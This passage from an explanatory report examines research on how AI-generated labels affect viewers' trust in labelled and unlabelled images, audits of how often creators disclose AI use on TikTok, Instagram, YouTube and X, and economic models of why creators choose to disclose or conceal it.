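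An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the labelled image by 0.27 standard deviations (about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1), and a "Misleading" label lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. The presence of labels raised belief in unlabelled images by about one-fifth as much, 0.057 standard deviations (about 0.02 on the same scale).

The researchers had planned to test the spillover as their main outcome, so it is less likely to be a chance finding than an effect they found by searching the data afterwards. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.014 to 0.100 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The experiment also used only 12 images, and the result might have been different with other images.

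According to the codebook, a rating counted as exposed only if the participant had already seen a label. Exposed ratings therefore came later in the survey on average, and the models don't adjust for that. The apparent effect of exposure would be too large if participants became more trusting as they went along, and too small if they became more suspicious.

### Real photographs or unlabelled fakes

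The spillover is harmful when it makes people believe in unlabelled AI images, but it is a benefit when the images are real photographs. Belief in the six real photographs averaged only about 0.63 out of 1, although every event in them had happened, so it had room to rise. Belief in unlabelled AI images averaged about 0.27.

Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore analysed the two kinds of image separately. Belief rose by a statistically significant 0.024 for real photographs and by a non-significant 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. The difference between the two increases was not significant either, and the researchers say that the study was too small to settle whether labels mostly help people trust real pictures. An equal rise for both kinds of image is still quite possible.

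*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint, provides further evidence of the effect from far more people. In two survey experiments with 11,044 participants in total, people evaluated political news posts, and those who saw labels on only some of the AI content found unlabelled content more authentic. Since two research teams have found a rise, the effect probably isn't a fluke of the German sample. Its size for unlabelled fakes, which matters most for the fraudster's clip, is still less certain.

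Even a small rise in belief in unlabelled AI images could outweigh the benefit of labelling if very few AI images are labelled. If the German estimates are correct, belief falls by 0.091 for each labelled AI image and rises by 0.019 for each unlabelled one. Labels then reduce average belief in AI images only if they cover more than about 17% of them. If the rise for unlabelled images is at the top of its confidence interval, the threshold is about 25%. Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment implies a similar threshold for fact-check warnings, about 26%.

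These thresholds are rough. They assume that the spillover is as large when labels are rare as it was in the experiment, where labels covered half of the AI images. It would probably be smaller, since people who see few labels have less reason to expect them. The calculation also counts every post equally, so a labelled fantasy of a flooded street counts as much as an unlabelled appeal for donations, even though believing the appeal costs viewers money. Pawelczyk and colleagues similarly argue that the ratio of spillover to direct effect is a poor measure of harm, because a tiny rise in belief can matter when it applies to a great deal of unlabelled misinformation.

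### False claims with genuine pictures

AI labels can also make people more likely to believe falsehoods that involve no AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge news posts as true or false. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI images, and one saw labels with some errors.

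The researchers had considered three ways people might use the labels. Labels might remind people to think harder about every post, which should improve their judgements throughout. They might make people think harder only about labelled posts. Or people might treat a label as a sign that the claim is false, and a missing label as a sign that it is true.

The results best fit the explanation that people simply relied on the label. Labels lowered belief in both true and false claims with AI images. They also raised belief in false claims with human-made images, but not in true ones. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though this difference only just reached statistical significance.

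The human-made images shown with false claims were correctly left unlabelled. Participants who thought these images were real were right, but they also seem to have taken the missing label as evidence that the captions were true. This goes beyond the implied authenticity effect, because the label only covers how an image was made, not whether its caption is accurate.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may trust the platform to label anything false, and so assume that an unlabelled post has been checked. Alternatively, labels may draw people's attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as giving a real photograph a false date. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and each would need a different remedy. Explaining what the label means could correct the misplaced trust in the platform, but it might only draw more attention to AI.

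They also conclude that people who are used to labels are more likely to fall for unlabelled AI images. The evidence for this is weaker. People in the group with labelling errors were worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than people who saw correct labels throughout. But some AI images in that group were missing their labels, which would produce this difference even if nobody trusted unlabelled images more than before.

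Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for headlines. Their participants didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "False", so they had little reason to take a missing label to mean "True". Pictures may also persuade people in a way headlines don't, because a real photograph looks like evidence for whatever the caption says.

### Correcting the inference

If viewers overestimate coverage, telling them that many AI-made posts have no label may not help. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes, in its review of earlier research, that the implied truth effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy.

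People may also rely on labels they know to be incomplete. In the group that saw correct labels on every AI image, 67% told Höltervennhoff and colleagues that they had noticed unlabelled AI images. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Still, most participants evidently did not assume that coverage was perfect, and people who saw labels relied on them anyway. The formula may be a better description of how viewers should reason than of how they do. Someone who looks at each post for a few seconds probably doesn't estimate coverage at all, and just notices whether the post has a label.

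Labelling real content as well may be more effective. When Pennycook and colleagues added "Verified" labels to their experiment, the implied truth effect disappeared, presumably because unlabelled headlines now seemed unchecked. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing "Human-made" labels in the same way.

Self-disclosure can't reliably supply labels for real media. The fraudster who leaves the AI switch off can just as easily tick a box to claim he filmed the flood himself, and his false declaration would be worse than no label. Such labels need evidence. YouTube's "Captured with a camera" label appears, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, when a video's C2PA metadata confirms its origin. The weather creator could benefit from this label when she films real floods, if her camera adds the metadata and her editing software keeps it.

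### Suspicion of everything

Labels might also make viewers doubt unlabelled posts. Each label reminds viewers that AI content is common and hard to recognise, and those who start looking for it may think they see it everywhere.

Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, tested whether seeing labelled AI images made people more likely to think that later, unlabelled AI images were made by humans. The total effect was close to zero. They attribute this to two opposing influences: the labels implied that unlabelled images were authentic but also made people more sceptical in general.

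These influences match the two unknowns in the formula. Noticing labels may raise a viewer's estimate of how much AI content gets labelled, which makes an unlabelled post look safer, but it may also raise her estimate of how much AI content there is, which makes the post look riskier. The near-zero total effect is more secure than the estimates of the two separate influences, because separating them usually requires assumptions that random assignment can't guarantee. The total also concerns unlabelled fakes specifically, and Pawelczyk and colleagues found no significant rise for those either. The evidence that labels make people trust unlabelled AI images is therefore weaker than the evidence that they make people trust unlabelled images in general.

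Labels could matter even if their average effect on belief in unlabelled posts is zero. If they make half of viewers more trusting of these posts and the other half more suspicious by the same amount, the trusting half becomes easier to deceive.

Evidence that AI labels cause widespread suspicion is also limited. Wang and colleagues found that an AI label on a news article did not make British readers more concerned about online misinformation in general. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, participants in every group leaned towards calling claims false, but labels did not strengthen that tendency. Stronger interventions do seem to risk causing wider suspicion. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research by Hoes and colleagues in which three strategies against misinformation reduced belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of accurate information. In Clark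 and Lewandowsky's study, a general warning that deepfakes exist likewise made viewers less willing to rely on a genuine video.

### Doubting a real photograph

Many people already doubt real pictures, with or without labels. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults read the same news article about protests in California. Some saw the original news agency photograph, and others saw a closely matching AI-generated image. Participants then answered yes or no to whether the image was AI-generated.

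Of the people who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those who saw the AI image without a label. People evidently couldn't tell the two apart. Crediting the photographer reduced the share who mistook the real picture for AI only slightly, to 42.9%.

Readers had no "unsure" option, and about 50% would have said yes if everyone had guessed at random, so these figures don't show that nearly half were convinced the photograph was fake. The question itself may also have raised a suspicion that hadn't occurred to them. But people who can only guess whether a news photograph is real are easily persuaded to doubt it.

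Doubt may hurt publishers too. Overall, the AI image and its label made little difference to how many readers asked for the outlet's newsletter. But demand was about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the image was AI-generated, even when it was a real photograph. Adena and colleagues plausibly interpret this as an effect of belief, but they randomly assigned only the pictures. Existing distrust of the outlet could instead explain both why some readers suspected its photographs and why fewer of them wanted its newsletter.

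### The liar's dividend

People who want to escape blame can take advantage of this uncertainty. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. As the public learns that convincing fakes exist, it becomes easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Suppose the seaside town really does flood, and the weather creator films water pouring through a barrier that the council had promised to repair. A councillor can say that the video is AI-generated, and he can escape blame without proving it if enough people are unsure.

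AI labels could help or hinder someone who falsely claims that a creator's real video is AI-generated. If viewers expect AI content to have a label, the missing label counts against the claim, and the implied authenticity effect makes viewers more likely to trust the video. If labels have mainly taught viewers that anything might be AI, the claim becomes more plausible. The creator's earlier labels could also support or weaken the claim, because they show both that she uses AI and that she says so when she does.

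Someone who wants to dismiss genuine footage as fake would benefit most from a wrong AI label on it. In focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their survey, half of the participants thought that leaving AI images unlabelled was a more serious error than labelling real images as AI. But one group worried that AI labels on genuine historical photographs could lead people to question events such as the Holocaust. Self-disclosure carries less of this risk than automatic detection, since creators have little reason to declare their own real footage as AI. Someone who reposts another person's genuine video could still label it as AI to discredit it.

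### What a ten-minute survey can't show

The typical participant finished Pawelczyk and colleagues' survey in about ten minutes, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey took about as long. People see AI labels on social media for months or years, and their reactions could change over that time. A rise of 0.02 after three labels might grow as viewers get used to seeing AI content marked, or fade if they stop noticing the labels.

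Viewers can also learn from experience how much AI content goes unlabelled. Nobody in these surveys believed an unlabelled picture and discovered a week later that AI had made it. A few such discoveries might correct an exaggerated belief in labels, or destroy trust in them altogether. One focus group participant told Höltervennhoff and colleagues, "if it even happens once then no trust". But people often predict their own reactions badly, and many viewers will never learn which pictures fooled them.

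The surveys also made people unusually attentive by asking them to judge whether each event was real, which few people do while scrolling. Half of the images were AI-generated, so labels appeared often. In an ordinary feed, viewers might miss most labels and infer nothing from their absence, which would make the spillover smaller. They might also be less careful with unlabelled posts than people who know they are being tested.

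Only four of the 877 participants in the German experiment were 65 or over, and the average age was 31. Older participants tended to find the pictures more authentic whether or not they were AI-generated, and Pawelczyk and colleagues think that older and less digitally skilled people may be especially susceptible to misleading AI content. The experiment can't show whether a missing label reassures older people more than younger people.

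These experiments also don't show what happens when viewers know that labels depend on creators' honesty. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants may have trusted the platform to label false posts, so they could have taken a missing label as a sign that the platform had checked the post. With self-disclosure, a missing label may mean only that the creator said nothing. Most people in the focus groups doubted that other users would be honest, and one called self-disclosure "probably the least trustworthy" method. Viewers who remember that labels depend on creators should read less into a missing one. But an unlabelled post looks the same whether the platform checked it or relied on its creator, so nothing on the screen would remind them.

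A platform could measure the long-term effect by hiding AI labels from a random group of users for several months while others still see them, then asking both groups to judge the same unlabelled posts. The test would need enough of both real and AI-made posts to tell whether labels had made people better judges or just more trusting.

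## How often creators disclose

Creators seem to disclose fewer than half of the AI-made posts on the large video platforms, and probably an even smaller share of realistic ones about wars, elections and disasters. The first estimate comes mainly from TikTok in 2025, and the second from a few dozen posts in 2026. Better figures are hard to get because calculating a disclosure rate requires counting the AI-made posts that creators didn't disclose, which are the hardest to find.

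### Large totals that say little

Platforms publish how many posts they have labelled, but not how many AI-made posts they host. TikTok's labels were on over 1.3 billion videos in late 2025, according to the Daily Mirror's *TikTok announces updates designed to increase transparency around AIGC*, and on over 3 billion by July 2026, according to ChannelX (2026).

The number of labeled AI videos on TikTok more than doubled, but that doesn't show that creators became more likely to disclose, because the total number of AI videos may have grown faster. For example, if labels covered half of TikTok's AI videos when 1.3 billion were labeled, the platform would have had 2.6 billion AI videos. If it had 10 billion by the following July, labels would have covered only 30% of them.

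The totals also mix creators' declarations with TikTok's own detection. C2PA, which develops the Content Credentials standard, attributes the 3 billion to Content Credentials, invisible watermarks, labelling tools and creator education. Meta counted over 330 million labelled items on Instagram in October 2024, but did not publish the number of AI-made items or the share that creators had declared.

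### Finding posts that nobody declared

Researchers have tried four ways of finding AI-made posts, and each can distort the disclosure rate.

Experts can judge which posts in a sample were made with AI, but this gives the right disclosure rate only if they recognise undisclosed posts as often as disclosed ones. Suppose creators disclose 30 out of 100 AI-made posts. If experts recognise 27 of those 30 but only 42 of the other 70, they will calculate a disclosure rate of 39%. Hiding the labels from the experts helps, but it may not remove the bias, because someone who wants a fake video of a flood to pass as real has good reason to pick the most convincing clip.

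Automated classifiers can check far more posts, but they miss some AI posts and wrongly flag some human-made ones. The wrongly flagged posts make the disclosure rate look lower than it is, especially where AI posts are rare. For example, if AI made 100 of 1,000 posts and creators disclosed 40 of those 100, the true rate is 40%. A classifier that catches 80% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 80 AI posts and 45 human-made ones. If it catches disclosed and undisclosed posts equally well, 32 of the 125 flagged posts will be disclosed, which gives a measured rate of 26%.

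Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a study by Chrysidis and colleagues of five years of posts on X that had attracted Community Notes, the corrections that other users write. About half of the image posts that classifiers identified as AI-generated mentioned AI. But posts that need correcting are an unusual sample, so this share may not apply to X as a whole, however accurate the classifiers were.

Searching for hashtags such as #aigenerated is much easier, but it finds only creators who have already mentioned AI. The results also include tutorials and discussions that contain no AI-made footage.

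Researchers can instead follow accounts known to post only AI content. They then don't have to judge each post separately, and they can include AI clips they would have mistaken for real footage. But these accounts are often run for mass production, and the sample leaves out creators who film most of their videos and generate a few.

A random sample of all posts would avoid the biases of searching by subject or account. *Measuring and Evaluating AI-Generated Content on TikTok* (Ye, Mehta and colleagues) describes a student project that compares creators' tags, TikTok's labels and a classifier's results on randomly chosen videos, without assuming that any of them is correct. The comparison can show where the three disagree, but an AI video that none of them identifies will still be counted as human-made.

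The main audits cover images and video, and their disclosure rates may not apply to writing, games or music. Annotators often recognise an AI picture by its visual flaws, but a short AI-written post has no such clues. Sites for artists and writers also tend to ask about authorship instead of realism.

### TikTok and Instagram in June 2025

For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, AI Forensics searched for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. It chose subjects such as health, history and Donald Trump so that the search wouldn't favour creators who mention AI. Two annotators independently examined the top 30 results for each search without seeing labels or captions.

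About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. On 16 June, 58% of that AI content had no label or other disclosure, and ten days later 41% had none. Creators had applied all but one of the labels. TikTok's own detection added so little that the share of AI posts with a disclosure was, at that time, almost the same as the share creators had disclosed.

The improvement over ten days may not be real. Across the two searches, the audit found 243 posts made entirely with AI imagery, 53% of them labeled, and 101 that mixed it with other material, 17% of them labeled. These figures imply that about 42% of the AI posts had labels and 58% didn't, which is hard to reconcile with the unlabeled share dropping to 41% in the second search. The 41% might be the share *with* a label. The audit also counted some videos more than once, which could explain part of the discrepancy. It is safer to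 conclude that creators disclosed around half of these posts, and quite possibly fewer.

The gap in disclosure rates between fully AI-generated and mixed posts is easier to interpret because it fits what creators say about minor edits and fair credit. But one or two generated shots can mislead viewers, especially if the footage around them is real.

On Instagram, three of the 13 AI posts had a label, but that sample is too small to estimate a rate. Instagram didn't require creators to label still images at the time, so some of the ten unlabeled posts may not have broken any rule.

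### Accounts that post only AI content

*Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for AI Forensics, tracked 354 TikTok accounts that used AI tools to produce posts in bulk. The researchers found the accounts by setting up a new TikTok profile, watching AI videos to the end and skipping everything else, so that TikTok would recommend more AI content.

In a breakdown of about 25,000 of the accounts' roughly 44,000 posts, creators had applied TikTok's AI label to 30% and disclosed AI in the caption or hashtags of another 12%. TikTok had labelled 1% itself, and 55% had no disclosure. TikTok's systems had apparently marked another 1% as not AI-generated.

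The two forms of self-disclosure add up to a rate of 42%. This is one of the few figures that comes close to a real disclosure rate, because it separates creators' labels from TikTok's and includes posts whose creators disclosed nothing. It is also close to the rate implied by the June audit, even though the researchers found the posts differently.

Labelling rates varied widely between accounts. Only 10% consistently labelled their content, while 30% never did. Among those that labelled any, 29% labelled more than nine-tenths of their posts and 23% labelled less than a tenth. Followers who see a label on one post therefore can't safely assume that the same account's unlabelled posts are real.

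Some of the inconsistency is probably carelessness, but some looks deliberate. Stanusch and colleagues saw creators remove AI hashtags from videos for a day and then restore them, perhaps to see whether the videos would spread further. Still, 85% of caption disclosures appeared within the first 80 characters, where viewers could read them without opening the full caption.

These accounts aren't typical of people who use AI, or even of mass producers. The researchers trained the profile in Italy, and its feed soon skewed towards particular trends, including sexualised images of women. One account uploaded 374 posts in a month, so a few prolific creators could also shift the overall rate. The 42% figure is good evidence about these accounts, but much weaker for people who only occasionally post AI clips.

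### Posts that already carry AI hashtags

*Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, a master's thesis (Kuipers, 2025), examined whether creators who add AI-related hashtags such as #ai to their videos also turn on the AI label. The sample was 12,315 videos with such hashtags, posted between November 2023 and March 2025.

On TikTok, creators had labelled 35.3% of the videos and the platform had labelled 1.5%. On YouTube Shorts, 51.9% had a label, but YouTube doesn't show who applied it. These percentages understate how often AI-made videos had labels, because some of the hashtagged videos, such as tutorials, contained nothing that needed one.

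Kuipers checked 308 videos from each platform against that platform's labelling rules. Of the TikTok videos that needed a label, 67% had one. But the sample was chosen so that half of its videos had labels, compared with 37% of the full TikTok collection. Adjusting for that lowers the figure to about 54%. The same adjustment raises YouTube's figure slightly, from 63% to about 65%.

The TikTok figure also depends on how one reads the rules. Most of the missing labels were on clearly unrealistic videos. Kuipers understood TikTok to require labels on these, but TikTok had told *Fortune* that the rule didn't cover cartoon-style content. If many of those videos needed no label, 54% is a poor measure of how well creators followed the rule.

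On YouTube, by contrast, about two-thirds of the labelled Shorts in the check didn't need a label, nearly always because the content was obviously unreal. Either creators were declaring more than YouTube asked, or YouTube was adding labels that its rules didn't require. A platform can therefore have a high label count even if few of the labels are on convincing fakes.

TikTok accepts a clear disclosure in the caption as an alternative to its own label, so a creator who wrote #aigenerated had arguably disclosed already. On that view, Kuipers partly measured how often creators disclose twice. The label is still useful because viewers are more likely to notice it than a hashtag among many others, but a missing label on these videos isn't evidence that the creator was hiding anything.

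Only eight creators in the collection posted on both YouTube and TikTok. One of them had labels on almost all of their Shorts but almost none of their TikToks. YouTube may have added some of those labels itself, but the case is still a reason not to treat a disclosure rate as a measure of character.

### Four platforms in August 2026

In a more recent study covering more platforms, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They searched for five terms about AI, such as "madewithai", and 15 terms connected with public risks, such as "war", "storm" and "politician". The table shows how many posts had an AI label and, where the platform's data showed it, who had applied the label.

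| Platform | Posts with an AI label: AI keywords | Posts with an AI label: risk keywords | Share of labels applied by creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 74% | 19% | 42% |
| TikTok | 50% | 11% | 37% |
| YouTube | 33% | 5% | Unknown |
| X | 18% | 1% | Unknown |

None of these percentages is a disclosure rate. The first two columns include human-made posts, which need no label. The last column covers only labeled posts, so it leaves out unlabeled AI-made posts.

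Suppose Instagram has 100 AI-made posts and 50 have labels. If creators applied 42% of the labels, they disclosed 21 posts, a rate of 21%. If 90 posts have labels, the same 42% means they disclosed about 38. If Instagram then detects and labels more of the posts that creators left unlabelled, the creators' share of labels will fall even if they disclose just as often.

Creators applied nearly all the TikTok labels in the 2025 AI Forensics audits but only 37% in the 2026 audit. The most likely reason is that TikTok now labels more posts itself. Some creators may also have stopped labeling their posts because they expect TikTok to do it, but the figures can't show whether they have.

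Three of the researchers annotated 500 posts from the collection to find AI-made posts without labels. Among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches, they found 43 deepfakes under the broad EU definition, and 14 of those (33%) had an AI label. With so few deepfakes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%, even if the posts were a random sample.

Platforms may have applied some of the 14 labels, so creators labeled at most a third of these 43 deepfakes. If creators applied about 40% of the labels, as they did across Instagram and TikTok, they disclosed five or six of the deepfakes, or about 13%. This estimate is rough because nobody knows who applied the labels on X and YouTube, and creators' share of labels may differ for risky subjects. Counting disclosures in captions would barely raise the estimate, since only one deepfake's caption mentioned AI.

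The annotators probably missed some AI-made posts. They counted a post as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs, and five posts that didn't meet this standard turned out to have AI labels. They may also have missed equally convincing posts that had no label, in which case the true labelling rate for deepfakes is lower than 33%.

Deletions could also affect the count. Within about two to four weeks of collection, four of the 75 deepfakes from all the searches had disappeared, including two labeled ones. An audit covers only posts that are still online, so if platforms or creators remove undisclosed deepfakes faster than disclosed ones, it will overstate how often creators disclosed.

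### Rarer where viewers most need it

In the annotated posts, labels were much more common on AI content found through AI keywords than through risk keywords. Only 20% to 50% of the AI posts found through risk keywords had a label, depending on the platform. This comparison covers only AI posts, so the difference isn't just that a search for "war" returns more real footage than a search for "deepfake".

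Creators' attitudes may partly explain why posts with AI keywords are labelled more often. Someone who writes "madewithai" in a caption wants viewers to know, or at least doesn't mind, so adding the label reveals nothing new. But a creator who posts an invented battle as news would expose the deception by labelling it. Rijsbosch and colleagues add that AI keywords might help platforms detect a post, and that creators who use them may be less likely to strip provenance signals from the file. Their data can't separate these explanations, because they don't always show whether the creator or the platform applied the label.

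Creators can also disclose AI use in a caption where few people will notice it. AI Forensics found an Instagram Reel with realistic AI-generated interviews of Iranians after an imagined fall of their government. The caption began "EXCLUSIVE: Interviewing Iranians", and viewers had to expand it to see the hashtag #ai and learn that the video was satire. The creator hadn't applied Instagram's AI label, although the rules required it. This post would count as disclosed in an audit of hashtags but not in an audit of labels alone, and the label audit would better reflect what most viewers saw.

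Reposting makes the disclosure rate for news and disasters harder to interpret. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* traced a TikTok video of a huge explosion, supposedly in Iran, to a YouTube channel that specialised in AI-generated blasts. The original creator had disclosed the use of AI in the description, the hashtags and a visible notice. The person who reposted the clip on TikTok disclosed nothing, and may not have known that AI made it.

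Audits count posts, so they record an unlabeled copy of a labeled AI video as undisclosed. If fifty people copy a weather creator's labeled flood clip and none of them mentions AI, an audit will find one disclosure in 51 posts. Low disclosure rates on subjects such as war and disasters may therefore partly reflect people reposting AI clips without the original creators' disclosures. Viewers are still more likely to see one of the unlabeled copies than the original.

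## What creators' incentives predict

A classic result in economics implies that if viewers could check creators' claims and were suspicious of creators who said nothing, almost all creators would disclose how they made their posts, even if no rule required it. Social media meets neither condition, which helps explain why so many creators don't disclose.

### Why sellers reveal bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explained the result with boxes of apples. A shopper can't see how many apples a box holds before paying, but can count them afterwards and hold the seller to any promise. The seller can therefore be vague but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the shopper should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the shopper should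 expect an empty box.

Suppose three sellers have boxes of 100, 50 and 30 apples. Shoppers know these numbers but not which box is which, and they pay one cent for each apple they expect to get. If all three sellers stay silent, each box sells for the average, 60 cents. The seller with 100 apples can earn more by stating the number. Shoppers then know that a silent seller has 50 or 30 apples, so they pay only 40 cents for a silent seller's box. The seller with 50 apples now earns more by stating the number too, so shoppers know that the remaining silent seller has 30.

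Economists call this process unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold facts but can't falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

Suppose viewers value a filmed clip at 100, a partly generated one at 50 and a fully generated one at 30. The creator who filmed everything would prove it, and the one who generated a few shots would then admit to only those. The creator who generated the whole clip could stay silent, because viewers would already assume that an undisclosed clip was fully generated.

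If viewers prefer human work, then, unraveling would lead human creators to prove that their work is human, making AI labels unnecessary. Platforms instead ask for a declaration only from creators who use AI, who have the least to gain from disclosing.

### Why this fails for AI content

Unraveling depends on claims that people can easily check. Grossman's examples include the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to test. "I made this without AI" is precise but hard to check. A camera's signed metadata can support a claim about a photograph, but an essay or a drawing may leave no evidence of how someone made it. If false claims are as easy to make as true ones, viewers have little reason to believe either, so unraveling can't start.

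Milgrom adds the stricter condition that the buyer must be able to tell when the seller is holding something back, in effect verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". Viewers of a ten-second clip can't tell whether its creator is holding something back.

Viewers also don't treat silence as bad news. In the experiments on unlabelled posts, people who saw AI labels on some posts trusted the unlabelled ones slightly more. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found a similar lack of suspicion in a simple laboratory game. Players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise. Many of the other players were too trusting when information was withheld, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their mistakes. On average, the players who withheld information accurately predicted how the others would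 respond.

Viewers on social media get little of that feedback, since they may never learn which unlabelled clips were made with AI. Their trust is still partly reasonable. An apple seller has only one good reason to stay silent, whereas most silent creators may have used no AI at all. Others don't know that their editing app used it, and some know that the rules exempt what they did. If nine in ten unlabelled posts are human-made, a viewer who assumed they were all made with AI would usually be wrong. It becomes reasonable to suspect unlabelled posts only once most people who work without AI start to prove it.

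Viewers seem suspicious of creators who disclose only a little. Altay and Gilardi found that readers who saw an unexplained "AI-generated" label apparently assumed that AI had done everything. Grossman's shopper similarly assumes the worst that a vague promise allows. Creators who disclose vaguely therefore face the suspicion that should fall on those who don't disclose at all.

Cost is another obstacle. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on disclosure, reports the standard result that when disclosure costs money, only sellers above some level of quality disclose. Ticking an AI box costs nothing, but proving that a picture is human-made can mean filming the work or keeping every draft. An illustrator who earns a few euros from a picture may not think that worthwhile.

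Viewers value AI content less, which is a different kind of penalty. It wouldn't stop unraveling by itself, because sceptical viewers would mark down a silent creator just as much. This penalty discourages disclosure only because creators can avoid it by saying nothing.

Creators also have little room to explain themselves. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer still isn't fooled, because he assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one he heard. A viewer who reasoned this way would take "I wrote the script myself" under a video as a hint that the creator had nothing better to say about the pictures, but few people read captions so closely.

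Unraveling is often incomplete in ordinary markets too. Dranove and Jin note that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones keep quiet, perhaps because patients still believe their own hospital is better than average. According to earlier research reviewed in Erlei, Cau and colleagues' *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), makers of healthy food tend to volunteer nutritional information, while makers of unhealthy food often don't. Mandatory labels have helped by making unfavorable information visible.

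Hygiene grades have also improved restaurants' practices, but inspectors assign those grades. A rule that requires creators to declare AI use relies on creators to report on themselves.

### Badges for human-made work

If creators who use AI won't disclose it, those who work without AI can try to distinguish themselves with a "human-made" badge. The badge works like the first seller's promise of 100 apples. If enough of these creators used one, viewers would have reason to suspect that pictures without it were made with AI.

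A badge is informative only if AI users don't find it worth faking. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) sets out the condition:

cost of the badge to a human maker < extra price that buyers pay for it < cost to an AI producer of a false claim

Suppose buyers pay €20 more for an illustration with a "human-made" badge, and the records needed to get the badge cost the illustrator €5. The illustrator then gains €15 from having it. Someone who generates pictures with AI would gain €20 by using the badge falsely. If exposure would cost that person €100 in lost sales and legal trouble, lying is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 20%.

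The same paper predicts that the extra price will rise as AI content becomes more common. That would help human makers, but it would also make lying more profitable. If the extra price were €40, the chance of exposure would have to be above 40% to deter the same person. The paper also argues that AI-made goods can't carry a human-made label without making the label false. This is true by definition, but a false label keeps its value until somebody discovers it is false.

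Existing schemes differ in how much they verify. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, offers a "Human Authored" mark for books written by a person, and allows minor AI help such as spell-checking. It relies mainly on the author's signed statement. Signing makes lying riskier for an author with a reputation to protect, but probably adds much less risk for someone who publishes dozens of generated books under invented names. YouTube's "Captured with a camera" label relies on signed metadata instead, so it is harder to fake, but it covers much less because painters and novelists can't use it.

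*Unspectacular Feed* makes a related distinction between signals that are reliable because they are hard to fake and signals that depend on people checking for abuse and punishing it. It puts AI labels in the second group, and a badge based on a promise belongs there too.

The extra value audiences place on a badge is also uncertain. The creative professionals in Carnevale and colleagues' study gained no reputation by saying they hadn't used AI. If that holds for social media, even a free badge would attract few creators. Buyers of paintings and novels may care more about human work than people scrolling through a feed do. Badges therefore seem more promising for artists and writers than for the weather creator, whose viewers mainly want to know whether the flood happened.

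### A model of the choice

Wu, Zhang and Mehra modeled the creator's decision mathematically in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (January 2026). Each creator makes one post and chooses whether to make it by hand, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and conceal it. The platform uses an imperfect detector and punishes creators it catches concealing AI use.

The model has eight quantities. The table gives the values for a worked example, and a handmade post is worth 1.

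| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Quality of an AI-made post | 1 |
| c | Cost of making a post by hand | 0.5 |
| δ | Cost of using AI, as a share of c | 0.5 |
| r | Platform's commission | 0.3 |
| β | Chance that the detector classifies a post correctly | 0.6 |
| f | Share of its value that a post keeps once viewers know AI made it | 0 to 1, depending on the creator |
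| k | Share of the remaining value that it keeps if the creator concealed this | 0.8 |
| p | Penalty that the platform imposes for concealment | 0, then about 0.11 |

The disclosure penalty that researchers have measured on social media corresponds to 1 − f. It varies between creators because their audiences differ. A creator of fantasy cartoons might have an f close to 1, while the weather creator's is probably much lower. Wu and colleagues assume that creators' values of f are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

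The creator's payoff is her share of the post's value minus the cost of making it:

- By hand: 1 − r − c
- With AI, concealed: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc
- With AI, disclosed: (1 − r)fv − δc

A creator's expected payoff from concealing AI use is an average of two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With probability 1 − β, the detector misses the post and it earns its full value, v. With probability β, the platform catches her. Viewers then discount the post once because AI made it and again because she hid this, which reduces its value to fkv, and she also incurs the penalty.

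Disclosure is at least as good as concealment when its payoff is at least as high. The commission and the cost of production are the same in both cases, so they cancel, leaving:

fv ≥ β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v

Moving the terms with f to the left gives fv(1 − kβ) ≥ (1 − β)v − βp, and dividing by v(1 − kβ) gives the cutoff:

f ≥ [(1 − β)v − βp] / [v(1 − kβ)]

This formula doesn't include the money AI saves, which affects whether a creator uses AI but not whether she discloses it. If the platform imposes no penalty, v cancels out, and the cutoff depends only on the chance of being caught and the extra loss of trust that follows. If the detector never catches anyone, the cutoff is 1, and a creator who cares only about her payoff gains nothing by disclosing, even when her audience doesn't mind AI.

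### A worked example

With the values in the table and no penalty, working by hand pays 0.2 whatever the audience thinks of AI. Concealing AI use pays 0.336f + 0.03, and disclosing it pays 0.7f − 0.25. The best choice depends on f:

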